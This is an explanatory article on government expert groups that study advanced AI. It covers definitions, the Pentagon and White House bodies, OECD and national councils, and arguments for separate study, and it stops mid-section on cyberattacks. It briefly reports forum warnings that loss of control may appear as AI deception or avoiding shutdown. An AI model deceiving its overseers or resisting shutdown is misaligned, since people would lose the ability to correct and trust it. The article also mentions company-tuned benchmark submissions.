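# Government expert study groups on advanced AI

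## What is an expert study group on advanced AI?

An expert study group on advanced AI is a group of experts whom a government appoints to investigate AI systems more capable than today's and advise on how the country should prepare for them. Its remit, also called its terms of reference, charter or mandate, is a written statement of what it must study, for whom, by when and with what powers. The group delivers findings, usually in a report, but cannot make rules. The subject is topical in late 2026 because two US government bodies, a Pentagon committee on future AI and a White House "Super Intelligence Force", are due to report early in 2027, though neither quite fits this definition.

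Such a group studies AI systems that may not exist yet, so its remit has to identify them by description. People use the available terms in very different ways.

### Advanced AI, frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

Advanced AI, the broadest of the four terms, means AI systems more capable and more general than those now in wide use, including systems that nobody has built. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as advanced. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for such systems. Some describe the form the AI would take, while others describe the technical path to it, the size of the change it would bring to society, or a particular dangerous capability.

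Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. General-purpose models can do many different kinds of task. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in October 2023 is well behind it three years later, so a remit about frontier AI comes to cover newer models without anyone amending it. Fixed thresholds, by comparison, go out of date. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* recounts that US export controls in the 1990s initially set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

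Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so two experts can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. The British officials asked experts in 2023 when a first AGI might arrive and got answers ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, and some probably reflects different definitions of AGI. The officials concluded that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", reasoning that a model's risks and benefits come from what it can do and how people use it. A model that far surpasses people at some tasks but lags behind them at others could be dangerous without meeting the usual definitions of AGI.

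Krafft and colleagues, whose study the Institute for Law & AI's review cites, nonetheless found that policymakers more often define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. They suggest that comparing AI with humans may steer policy towards future threats. That could be an advantage for a study group on advanced AI, since its subject is future systems.

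Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. It is the most speculative of the four terms, and it has also been the most confusing since September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces the order's definition to an existing section of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, which includes spam filters. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

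Not everyone has adopted the change. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence", its older meaning. For now, readers can't tell from the words "Super Intelligence" in a US federal body's name whether it studies future systems.

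### One committee, two definitions

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Department of Defense. The bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and distinguished it from narrow systems built for specific jobs. All five of the committee's duties depended on that definition. The committee would follow the technologies that could produce AGI, assess how US adversaries were pursuing it, analyse its military uses, write a strategy for adopting it, and plan defences against an adversary that had it.

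Congress passed a different version that December, as section 1535 of the annual defence policy act. The enacted text, listed in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), renames the committee and widens its subject. Members must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, with AGI as one case among others. They must also assess the effects of putting "advanced or general purpose" AI into the department's networks, and how adversaries might use AI of any kind. The text still uses the term AGI in several places but no longer defines it.

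If the members decided that AGI was forty years away, they would have little left to do under Rounds's wording, because there would be nothing to adopt and nobody to defend against for decades. The enacted wording would still require them to give Congress a policy for next year's models. The drawback of this wider wording is that members could fill much of their report with general-purpose AI already in use and say little about later systems. Since Congress left AGI undefined, the members will also have to decide for themselves what it means for a system to "approach" it.

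### Five kinds of public body

Governments get advice on AI from many sources, and an advisory body's name is a poor guide to what it can do. It helps to distinguish five kinds of body.

- A study group investigates a question, reports, and has no power to make rules. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned, are an international example.
- A general AI policy body advises on AI as a whole, mostly on adoption, skills, investment and the regulation of present uses. The nearest US equivalent is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, although its up to 24 members advise on all critical and emerging technologies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).
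- A task force of officials brings departments together to agree on what the government should do. The Super Intelligence Force includes the director of national intelligence, the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports.
- A standing institute is a permanent public body with its own technical staff, who can test models and build up knowledge from one year to the next. The UK AI Security Institute is one.
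- A regulator enforces binding rules and can often write them. The US Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over deceptive practices and demand documents from them.

In practice these bodies rely on one another. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report sits inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, so that study group depends on a standing institute for its staff work. At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force went outside its own membership and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The advisers are to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civil and military uses; and "model control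 and accountability". What matters in a study of advanced AI is who writes the findings and what they are asked to cover, and a government can have one without founding a separate group to write it.

### Three tests

Three questions measure how close any given body comes to the definition:

1. Does the remit name future or more capable systems?
2. Do the members sit because of their expertise or because of their office?
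3. Must the body produce findings that the government has to answer?

Whether a group studies future systems depends on its remit, not its title. The first International AI Safety Report grew out of a project called "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", but the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes the report's subject as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that write, code, translate or generate images. Companies were already selling all of those. The Pentagon committee has a vaguer name, but its remit clearly covers future systems. Other groups, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, fall in between. The panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, has findings in seven domains, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists. One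 covers the "trajectories" of AI, and the others range from economic effects to human rights and child safety. Such a panel does study future systems, but it has to divide its time between them and nearly everything else about AI.

Members of the Pentagon committee are chosen by office. Congress named thirteen posts, from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to the department's chief AI officer, and filled the remaining places with representatives of military departments, innovation centres and other parts of the Pentagon. No member has to have studied AI. One advantage of this approach is that a deputy secretary can order changes that a professor could only recommend. But senior officials are busy, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA*, an analysis of the defence act, that members may be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates with less authority and narrower briefs,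 which would lose the main advantage of appointing them.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

Expertise and independence can conflict when a government chooses members. British officials observed in 2023 that many of the experts who thought AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. Independent experts who had studied the implications for years generally could not see the inner workings of the models. A government has to decide how much of each problem to accept.

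The question about findings covers two duties, the group's duty to report and the government's duty to reply, and it is common to find one without the other. Congress required the Deputy Secretary of Defense to send the Pentagon committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and to publish the unclassified part, but it required nobody to respond. The Deputy Secretary also co-chairs the committee, so the department will in effect be reporting on its own plans. The International AI Safety Report gives governments even less to answer, because its experts make no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian department notes in *International AI safety report 2026*. A government can welcome such a report and do nothing. A duty to reply in writing is modest, but it obliges ministers either to accept a recommendation or to give a reason for refusing it.

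None of the bodies described so far clearly passes all three tests. The Pentagon committee covers the right subject, but its membership is wrong for a study group. The right people wrote the International AI Safety Report, but no government has to reply to it.

### What a study group cannot do

A study group cannot make rules or fine anyone. Unless a legislature gives it the power by statute, it also cannot compel a company to hand over documents, test results or access to an unreleased model, and has to ask for them. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 could issue subpoenas because Congress wrote that power into the law that created it.

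Having senior officials as members does not give a group legal power. The director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, but the group "has no statutory authority", according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026 its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, and Trump describes the accord that AI chief executives had signed the month before as "morally binding". Members keep the powers of their own offices. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, can still pursue a company through the commission, but that power would exist without the task force.

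The lack of any right to information matters more for advanced AI than for most subjects a government might study, because a few companies hold much of the evidence about the next generation of systems. The people building a model may have a fair idea of what its successor will do. According to the UK government paper, outsiders without access to models in development will continue to find monitoring difficult. A study group with no legal powers therefore relies on published tests, whatever a standing institute is free to share, and what companies choose to disclose. If it waits for better public evidence, clear proof may arrive too late to use, as the UN panel warned in the release that Xinhua quotes.

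## Why study advanced AI separately from AI in general?

Many governments already have a council or committee that advises them on AI. A second group for future systems costs money and competes for the same few experts, so its supporters have to explain why the existing body can't do the work. They give three reasons: laws and institutions take longer to build than models do, a general body sets future systems aside to deal with current issues, and the subject needs different experts. Some critics expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. Others consider AGI too vague to study, worry that a group would lend official weight to company claims, or would rather spend the effort on people whom AI is harming now.

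### Laws take longer to build than models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft had rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but none for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators added rules for these models during negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls this a pacing problem in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), in which technical progress takes months and policy progress takes years.

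In September 2025 the best AI systems could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person over two hours, according to Oliver Stephenson's briefing paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The length of task they could manage was doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about thirty-five-fold over a three-year legislative process. Stephenson warns that such extrapolation has many caveats, and skill at self-contained software tasks doesn't translate directly into effects on a country.

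Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, apply the argument to the EU. They think AGI could plausibly arrive in the 2030s or earlier, while EU policy often takes years and any change to taxes or the budget requires unanimity among member states. Hungary's veto of an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, for example, delayed the money and forced the EU to find another way to finance it. Negele and colleagues also see a danger in rushing. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres might look essential today but prove wasteful if the technology changes direction, and Europe may get only a few attempts. They therefore want a careful study soon, before any large commitment.

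All this supports an early start, but a general council could start early too. The argument also fails if AGI arrives very soon. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concede in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that under the shortest credible timelines many of the institutional preparations they discuss would not mature in time to be useful. The case is strongest if AGI arrives late enough for preparation to finish but too soon for legislation passed at the usual pace.

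### Present business crowds out future systems

In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, held a forum on AGI at the US Capitol. The roughly eighty attendees came from government, security institutions, universities, companies and civil society. Several speakers complained that the US government's work on AI was fragmented and "largely oriented toward today's applications". According to the Federation, the government had spent heavily on developing and adopting AI but had no robust contingency plans for future systems that pose risks to all of society.

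Schools want guidance on chatbots this term, and companies want to know which rules apply to them. A system that nobody has built has no users or victims to complain to ministers, so advisers can always postpone discussing it. The UN's scientific panel, with its seven domains, faces the same pressure to deal with current systems first.

The structure of government can have the same effect. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that the UK's risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, a category for long-running problems, which leaves little provision for a sudden AI emergency. Negele and colleagues describe separate but interdependent EU strategies for computing, data, investment and adoption. They found limited coordination between the European Commission's departments and the member states, and too little integration for a subject that spans all these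 fields.

Most of the evidence for crowding out is testimony from people who already think the subject is neglected, and some of them attended a forum that the Future of Life Institute paid for. One counterexample is *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, which grew out of a day-long exercise that the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister, co-hosted in spring 2025. An existing office can evidently study future systems when it chooses to. Continuing that work beyond a single day is harder, and a separate group would have no other business to distract it.

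### The subject needs different experts

A body that advises on adoption and skills needs employers, educators and people who know the regulations. Negele and colleagues want a different team for the study they propose: AI researchers who know the most capable systems, including some who work at the companies building them; economists who study advanced AI; experts on security and geopolitics; and lawyers. They would let the lead author pay several times normal EU salaries to recruit these people.

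Forecasting AI is a different skill from researching it. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction, while people with good forecasting records often know little about AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which group to trust more on AGI. They cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. A study group of eminent computer scientists could therefore get the timing badly wrong, and would benefit from including professional forecasters.

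Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend and they cannot easily stop it, needs its own specialists. Several speakers at the Capitol forum warned that it might appear as a long pattern of behaviour, including deception or avoiding shutdown, instead of a single visible error. National security work also needs people who can read classified material and understand attacks on computer networks. A July 2026 briefing from the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that advances in AI may show up in cybersecurity before they appear in benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. If so, a specialist in network attacks might notice an advance before an AI researcher does.

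The argument for a separate body is much stronger for forecasting, control and security than for other fields, because economists and lawyers would be useful on either kind of body. The pool of specialists is also small. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the World Economic Forum's council. He sat on a panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly too, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. If every country set up its own group, many of them would be asking the same people.

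### What the proposals would create

Of the people who make these arguments, Negele and colleagues come closest to proposing a study group. They ask the President of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" from one lead author with technical credibility and high political standing. The author would have a small expert team, about six months, and freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions, and would present the report to the European Council, where the heads of national governments meet. The report would cover economic benefits and sovereignty, the readiness of institutions and society, and international stability. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it would recommend specific actions, with a deadline and a responsible party for each.

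Negele and colleagues model their proposal on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and president of the European Central Bank. Eleven Commission staff supported Draghi, along with outside academics. A year later the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations, about 11 per cent. Negele and colleagues acknowledge this but credit Draghi with changing how European institutions discuss competitiveness. Their proposal meets two of the three tests in the previous section, because it names future systems and relies on experts, but it fails the third because the European Council would not have to reply. It also concerns the EU as a whole, so a national government would have to adapt it.

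The Federation of American Scientists presents six policy options for discussion. The closest to a study group is a government-wide coordination hub for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, where US agencies pool intelligence on terrorism. The hub would be a permanent government office that collects threat reports, analyses emerging risks and supports joint exercises, but does not direct AI development. Other options include public capacity to test models and secure channels for companies to report incidents. The federation does not attribute any of the options to individual participants.

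In May 2026, the World Economic Forum published *Timelines and Policy Preparedness*, another paper from its AGI council. The council argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive keeps delaying action, and that policymakers should concentrate on preparing instead of predicting. It recommends scenario planning, governance that follows the evidence and "no-regrets" actions, steps worth taking whether AGI comes soon, late or never. The Forum's summary of the paper does not name a new public body to carry out these recommendations. Anyone who wants a national study group can use the reasoning in all three proposals, but only the European one asks for anything similar.

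### Do existing laws leave AGI out?

In 2024 the Millennium Project, a Washington think tank that studies the future, argued more bluntly for separate work. Its paper *AGI Background* divides AI into narrow (ANI), general (AGI) and super, and counts generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, as narrow. The paper lists the EU AI Act, China's Artificial Intelligence Law, a UN General Assembly resolution and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed at a British summit in 2023. It says they all "address ANI, not AGI", which, if true, would mean that governments had made almost no start on AGI.

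The AI Act contradicts the claim. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition has no upper limit, so an AGI model on sale in the EU would easily meet it. The Act's strictest duties for such models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations (ten million billion billion). Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among the risks they must assess. Negele and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all committed to the code.

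Other items on the list are doubtful too. China had not passed an artificial intelligence law in 2024, although it regulated particular uses. The Bletchley Declaration is mainly about highly capable general-purpose models and warns of "unintended issues of control". The underlying mistake is to class such models as narrow AI. The Millennium Project later described narrow AI as "systems optimized for specific tasks", which hardly fits a model that can write code, translate a contract and plan a holiday. Yet its August 2026 press release still referred to a transition "from today's narrow AI to AGI" (The Millennium Project, 2026).

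The AI Act regulates companies that put models on the market, and it exempts AI that governments use exclusively for defence or national security. It would apply to AGI as a product, but it doesn't cover what a finance ministry should do if income tax collapses because machines do most of the work, or what a defence ministry should do if a rival gets AGI first. The Millennium Project has more recently pointed out, correctly, that no international framework exists specifically for AGI as one does for civil aviation. A study group could examine these gaps. In 2024 the project proposed a national licensing system for AGI, which would be a job for a regulator rather than a study group. Under that proposal, the US standards agency NIST would prepare simulations to test a system's safety before it got a licence.

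### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI calls for exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will likewise spread only as fast as people and organisations can change, however fast laboratories improve the models. In slides of the same title on the World Bank's website, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will come "over decades". They advise policymakers to make society more resilient and help the technology spread.

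On the view that AI is a normal technology, the general AI policy body already has most of the right agenda, since much of its work is spreading the technology. A group focused on superintelligence might do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic interventions based on the idea that superintelligent AI would be hard to control could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

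The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress towards superintelligence, replied to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The main problem with comparing AI to electricity is that an electric motor could not redesign the factory. If AI systems can do much of the research that improves AI, and much of the work of fitting it into a business, the historical delays may shrink, though nobody knows yet by how much.

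A government can justify a study without settling that dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, but say they cannot be certain of it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that a country this unsure has to plan for the range of possible outcomes, not only the most likely one. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a "first-rate policy goal", and that is largely a study group's job. Their essay gives much stronger reasons to reject certain recommendations than to reject studying the question.

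### Is AGI too ill-defined to study?

Some AI researchers think the arrival of AGI is the wrong thing to ask about. AI systems have uneven abilities, so one may write code like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning. If that continues, there is no single scale for measuring progress towards AGI and no agreed way to combine results from different fields. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that exceeds human performance in 80 per cent of domains. That system might be close to AGI or far from it, because the remaining 20 per cent could prove easy or extremely hard.

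Some argue that the definition of AGI can still be coherent when systems have uneven abilities. If AGI means performing every task at the level of a human expert, an uneven system has not reached it yet. They grant that this makes intermediate progress hard to interpret, and recommend tracking several capabilities instead of one threshold. They also consider the deeper worry that researchers may lack shared standards of evidence, in which case more data will not settle the argument. Even then, an expert study group could be useful by making each side state its assumptions.

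Speakers at the Capitol forum described AGI in ways that would lead a study group to very different subjects. One described it as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power, another as "deception machines", and a third as a system that could "automate the process of automation". A group working from the first description would study jobs and productivity, from the second, propaganda and military intelligence, and from the third, the laboratories themselves. Participants wanted definitions that named capabilities, such as automating much of research and development or working alone over long periods. The objection is therefore serious for a group told only to "study AGI", and much weaker for one given a list of capabilities to investigate.

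### Would a group lend official weight to company claims?

AI companies can gain from the belief that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up the development they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in the number of transistors per chip became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An official report could similarly help a company's forecast come true, especially if most of the evidence came from the company.

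That evidence warrants caution. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Outside evaluators often get much lower scores than developers report. Employees of AI companies could bring the same interests into a study group, so conflict-of-interest rules matter.

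The best reply is that company forecasts reach ministers even without an expert group's endorsement. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a budget conference that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". A group that examined such claims in public would be an improvement if it had its own evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent tests of models and adversarial review of influential forecasts, by institutions separate from the organisations whose futures are being predicted. A government that can't provide that independence may be better off without a group, because a poorly informed official report would be harder to challenge than a press release.

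### Do present harms deserve the effort instead?

The last objection is that studying hypothetical systems takes money, skilled staff and parliamentary time away from addressing harms to which AI already contributes, such as misinformation, sexual deepfakes and job losses. These harms have identifiable victims whom a legislature could help now. A review in the legal journal Jotwell of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the related point that their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on the "here-and-now harms" of generative AI, or of the more powerful versions that will soon follow.

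Defenders of a separate group can agree with all of this. A separate group means the general body does not have to spend its own time studying future systems. Some of the work would also serve both purposes, because a government that can test models independently and receive incident reports can do the same for products already on sale. But the separation isn't complete, because both bodies report to the same ministers, and a dramatic finding about superintelligence could easily draw press coverage away from deepfakes. The objection is strongest where a government has done little about present harms and would be setting up the new group instead of acting on them.

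### Where the two sides part

The main factual disagreement is over how quickly a more capable model changes the world outside the laboratory. Evidence on this should accumulate, and Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how deeply businesses build AI into their operations and what share of AI research AI systems perform. Slow adoption would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while a rapid rise in automated research would support the AI Futures Project's.

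The two sides also disagree about which mistake is worse. Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays valuable if progress slows, whereas preparing for slow progress leaves Europe dangerously exposed if it speeds up. Whether they are right depends on what a government does to prepare. Expert staff, emergency plans and exercises are cheap and have other uses. If the forecast is wrong, a vast data centre could waste a lot of money and a harsh restriction on research could do needless harm. Negele and colleagues themselves list premature preparation as a problem for their report to solve.

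If AGI is decades away, the argument from slow legislation is much weaker, because parliaments would have time to learn from what happens. The argument from expertise is less affected, since governments need people who understand network attacks and failures of control for next year's models too. Crowding out would continue, and would probably get worse, but postponing the subject would do less harm. The objections about company claims and present harms would be stronger. A government that expected a long wait would still have reason to commission one short study, with an agreed date or set of warning signs for reopening the question, but little reason to keep a permanent separate group.

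## How does the remit differ from that of a general AI policy body?

The remits of general AI policy bodies and study groups on advanced AI overlap in practice. Some general bodies must study emerging risks, and experts appointed to think about the future often end up discussing the present. The clearest difference is that a study group starts from AI's capabilities, while a general body starts from how the country should use and regulate AI and considers capabilities only as far as they affect that advice.

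### Two expert groups at the OECD

The OECD, an international organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has had both a general expert group on AI policy and one on advanced AI. Its committee on the digital economy agreed in May 2018 to form the general group, AIGO, to scope principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI", according to the OECD (2024). AIGO had over fifty members. The OECD's list of participants shows that countries mostly sent officials from ministries and public agencies, alongside people from IBM, Microsoft, trade unions and privacy groups.

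AIGO first met in September 2018. *Artificial intelligence AI the OECD starts discussing general and policy principles*, from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD, reports that people expected the OECD's AI principles to range from democratic values to operating requirements for AI systems. According to the OECD, AIGO's members produced a common description of an AI system and a framework for its life cycle. This work fed into the OECD AI Principles, which ministers adopted in May 2019. Principles can apply to future systems, but AIGO did not have to work out what those systems would be or when they would arrive.

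The Expert Group on AI Futures, which the OECD announced in July 2023, has to consider how AI may develop. In its concept note, the OECD asks the group to identify "key milestones" in the development of advanced AI, its medium to long-term benefits and risks, and policies that could shape the outcome. The group also considers the "possible long-term advent" of AGI, which the note defines as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad spectrum of activities. This is a higher bar than most definitions, which only require AGI to match people. The remit also covers present-day systems such as generative AI.

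The group's early work stayed close to present-day concerns. In their first year, members identified 21 potential benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, then chose the ten most important of each. The ten policy priorities in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* include clearer liability rules and adequate risk management, which a general body could also have recommended. *AI's potential futures*, the OECD's summary of that report, describes the ten risks as "present today".

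In June 2024 the members broadly agreed to stick to future-oriented subjects and leave near-term ones to other OECD groups, according to the OECD (2024). They disagreed about AGI, although it was in their remit. Some wanted dedicated work on it and asked what would happen if it arrived by 2027. Others thought it already got too much attention, or that big technology companies promoted it to raise money.

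That November, members settled on writing scenarios (OECD, 2025). The following March, some suggested covering only what frontier models might be able to do at future dates, because predicting how widely people would use them was even harder. The proposed target year was 2035, but members worried that this could miss rapid advances and agreed to consider several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035 (OECD, 2025).

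*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper on which the group commented, sets out four scenarios. In the slowest, progress stalls at about the level of late 2025. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030. The paper is much closer to the remit than the earlier list of priorities, but it appeared two and a half years after the group began. A government could save some of that time by writing the narrower subject into the remit from the start.

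### National bodies with a general remit

In April 2026 India created an AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) to coordinate AI policy across government. Its members are ministers and senior officials, including a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The terms of reference, which the information portal Vikaspedia reproduces, cover coordination between ministries and regulators, "emerging risks", and gaps in the law. AIGEG must sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills, laws and workforce are ready. It must also produce a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, with an assessment of which jobs AI will affect, where, and how far it will replace or assist workers.

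AIGEG looks further ahead than the OECD's scenarios for 2030, but it studies jobs and deployment instead of capabilities. A long time horizon alone does not make a body a study group on advanced AI. Jobs and deployment are hard to separate from capabilities, though, because estimating how much work AI will automate by 2036 requires some view of what it will be able to do by then.

AIGEG has a Technology and Policy Expert Committee for that kind of knowledge. AIGEG sets the strategic direction and the committee supplies expert advice, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), an order from India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), gives the committee six duties, including providing "inputs on new and emerging capabilities of AI", identifying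 risks, following policy abroad and advising on diplomacy. The members include two professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology and representatives of three industry bodies. They could study advanced AI under the duty on new capabilities, but a briefing on the latest chatbots could also satisfy it.

Australia's temporary expert group had a much narrower remit. It first met on 2 February 2024 and was due to run until 30 June. The Australian Government (2024) wanted advice on "testing, transparency, and accountability measures" for AI in "legitimate, but high-risk settings", and appointed experts in fields including law, ethics and technology. Five months is a reasonable time to advise on what developers should test and disclose. The government did not ask the group to consider whether the same measures would work for much more capable systems.

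Ireland's AI Advisory Council had more freedom to choose its topics. The government set it up in January 2024, initially for two years, and Business Post's *New government taskforce on AI to ‘rapidly’ respond to disruption* presented it as a way to react quickly to emerging technology. According to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*, its members answer government requests, talk to the public about AI, and choose further topics from "the current and future AI landscape". They could therefore have studied AGI without a change to their remit.

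The Council's membership and working methods suited it better to general advice. According to eolas Magazine's *New AI Advisory Council convenes*, its unpaid members had to meet at least three times a year and take account of existing government policies. They included lawyers, entrepreneurs, computer scientists and a former trade union official. One worked for OpenAI, but as a privacy lawyer, and none of the published biographies mentions forecasting or testing frontier models. When the Council published recommendations, the enterprise minister promised that the government would consider them, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland’s AI Advisory Council publishes landmark recommendations*. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) announced that two former members have since agreed to join the board of Ireland's new AI Office, which will work on regulation.

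In the Netherlands, members of parliament Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) proposed a new general council on AI in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*. The council would advise on opportunities and risks without waiting for a request. They argued that the government had a "blind spot" for AI and that independent experts could point out new trends sooner. Their motion did not specify a kind of AI or a time horizon. The lower house adopted it in October 2025, against the government's advice.

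Parliament had asked for independent experts on AI. The government replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to the lower house from Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs. Van Marum listed six institutions that already advise on AI, including the Social and Economic Council and the Cyber Security Council, and did not want new structures that overlapped or got in each other's way. He instead gave the task to a recently formed council on the national digitalisation strategy. That council covers digital policy, with AI as one of its priorities, and some of its members are from government.

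### The two remits side by side

The table compares a typical general remit with a remit for advanced AI. Real bodies often combine elements of both.

| | General AI policy body | Study group on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | AI of every kind that people use now or will use soon | Systems more capable than today's, described by what they could do |
| Time horizon | Usually the next few years, though India's roadmap covers ten | Several future dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
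| Main questions | Where should the country use AI, who is accountable for it, and which laws need changing? | What might AI be able to do, how much warning would there be, and what has to be ready beforehand? |
| Kinds of evidence | Adoption surveys, labour statistics, reported incidents and public consultations | Capability tests, trends in performance and computing power, forecasts and scenarios |
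| Expertise needed | Law, ethics, economics, business, labour relations and public administration | AI research, model testing, forecasting and security, with help from economists and lawyers |
| Access to secret or company information | Occasionally useful | Often essential, especially for unreleased models and foreign programmes |
| Outputs | Principles, guidance, proposals for legislation and plans for adoption | Scenarios, forecasts, indicators and plans for what to do if they appear |

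The OECD's experts are volunteers who must keep the group's documents confidential but have no right to company information (OECD, 2024). In March 2025 a policy manager from Anthropic showed the AI Futures group how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help congressional staff analyse and draft legislation. The public could already use that model, and the experts would have learned more about the future from a demonstration of an unreleased one.

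The published remits of the Irish and Australian groups do not give members any special access either. India's AIGEG could receive intelligence through the national security official among its members, but its terms leave open whether the expert committee would see any of it.

### AI in cyberattacks under each remit

Both kinds of body would have reason to study the use of AI in cyberattacks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found more evidence of AI being used in real attacks, according to a summary by RealKM (2026). The OECD's *AI’s potential futures* cites convincing phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords, and AI that finds weaknesses in energy grids. It also notes that AI reduces the technical skill an attacker needs.

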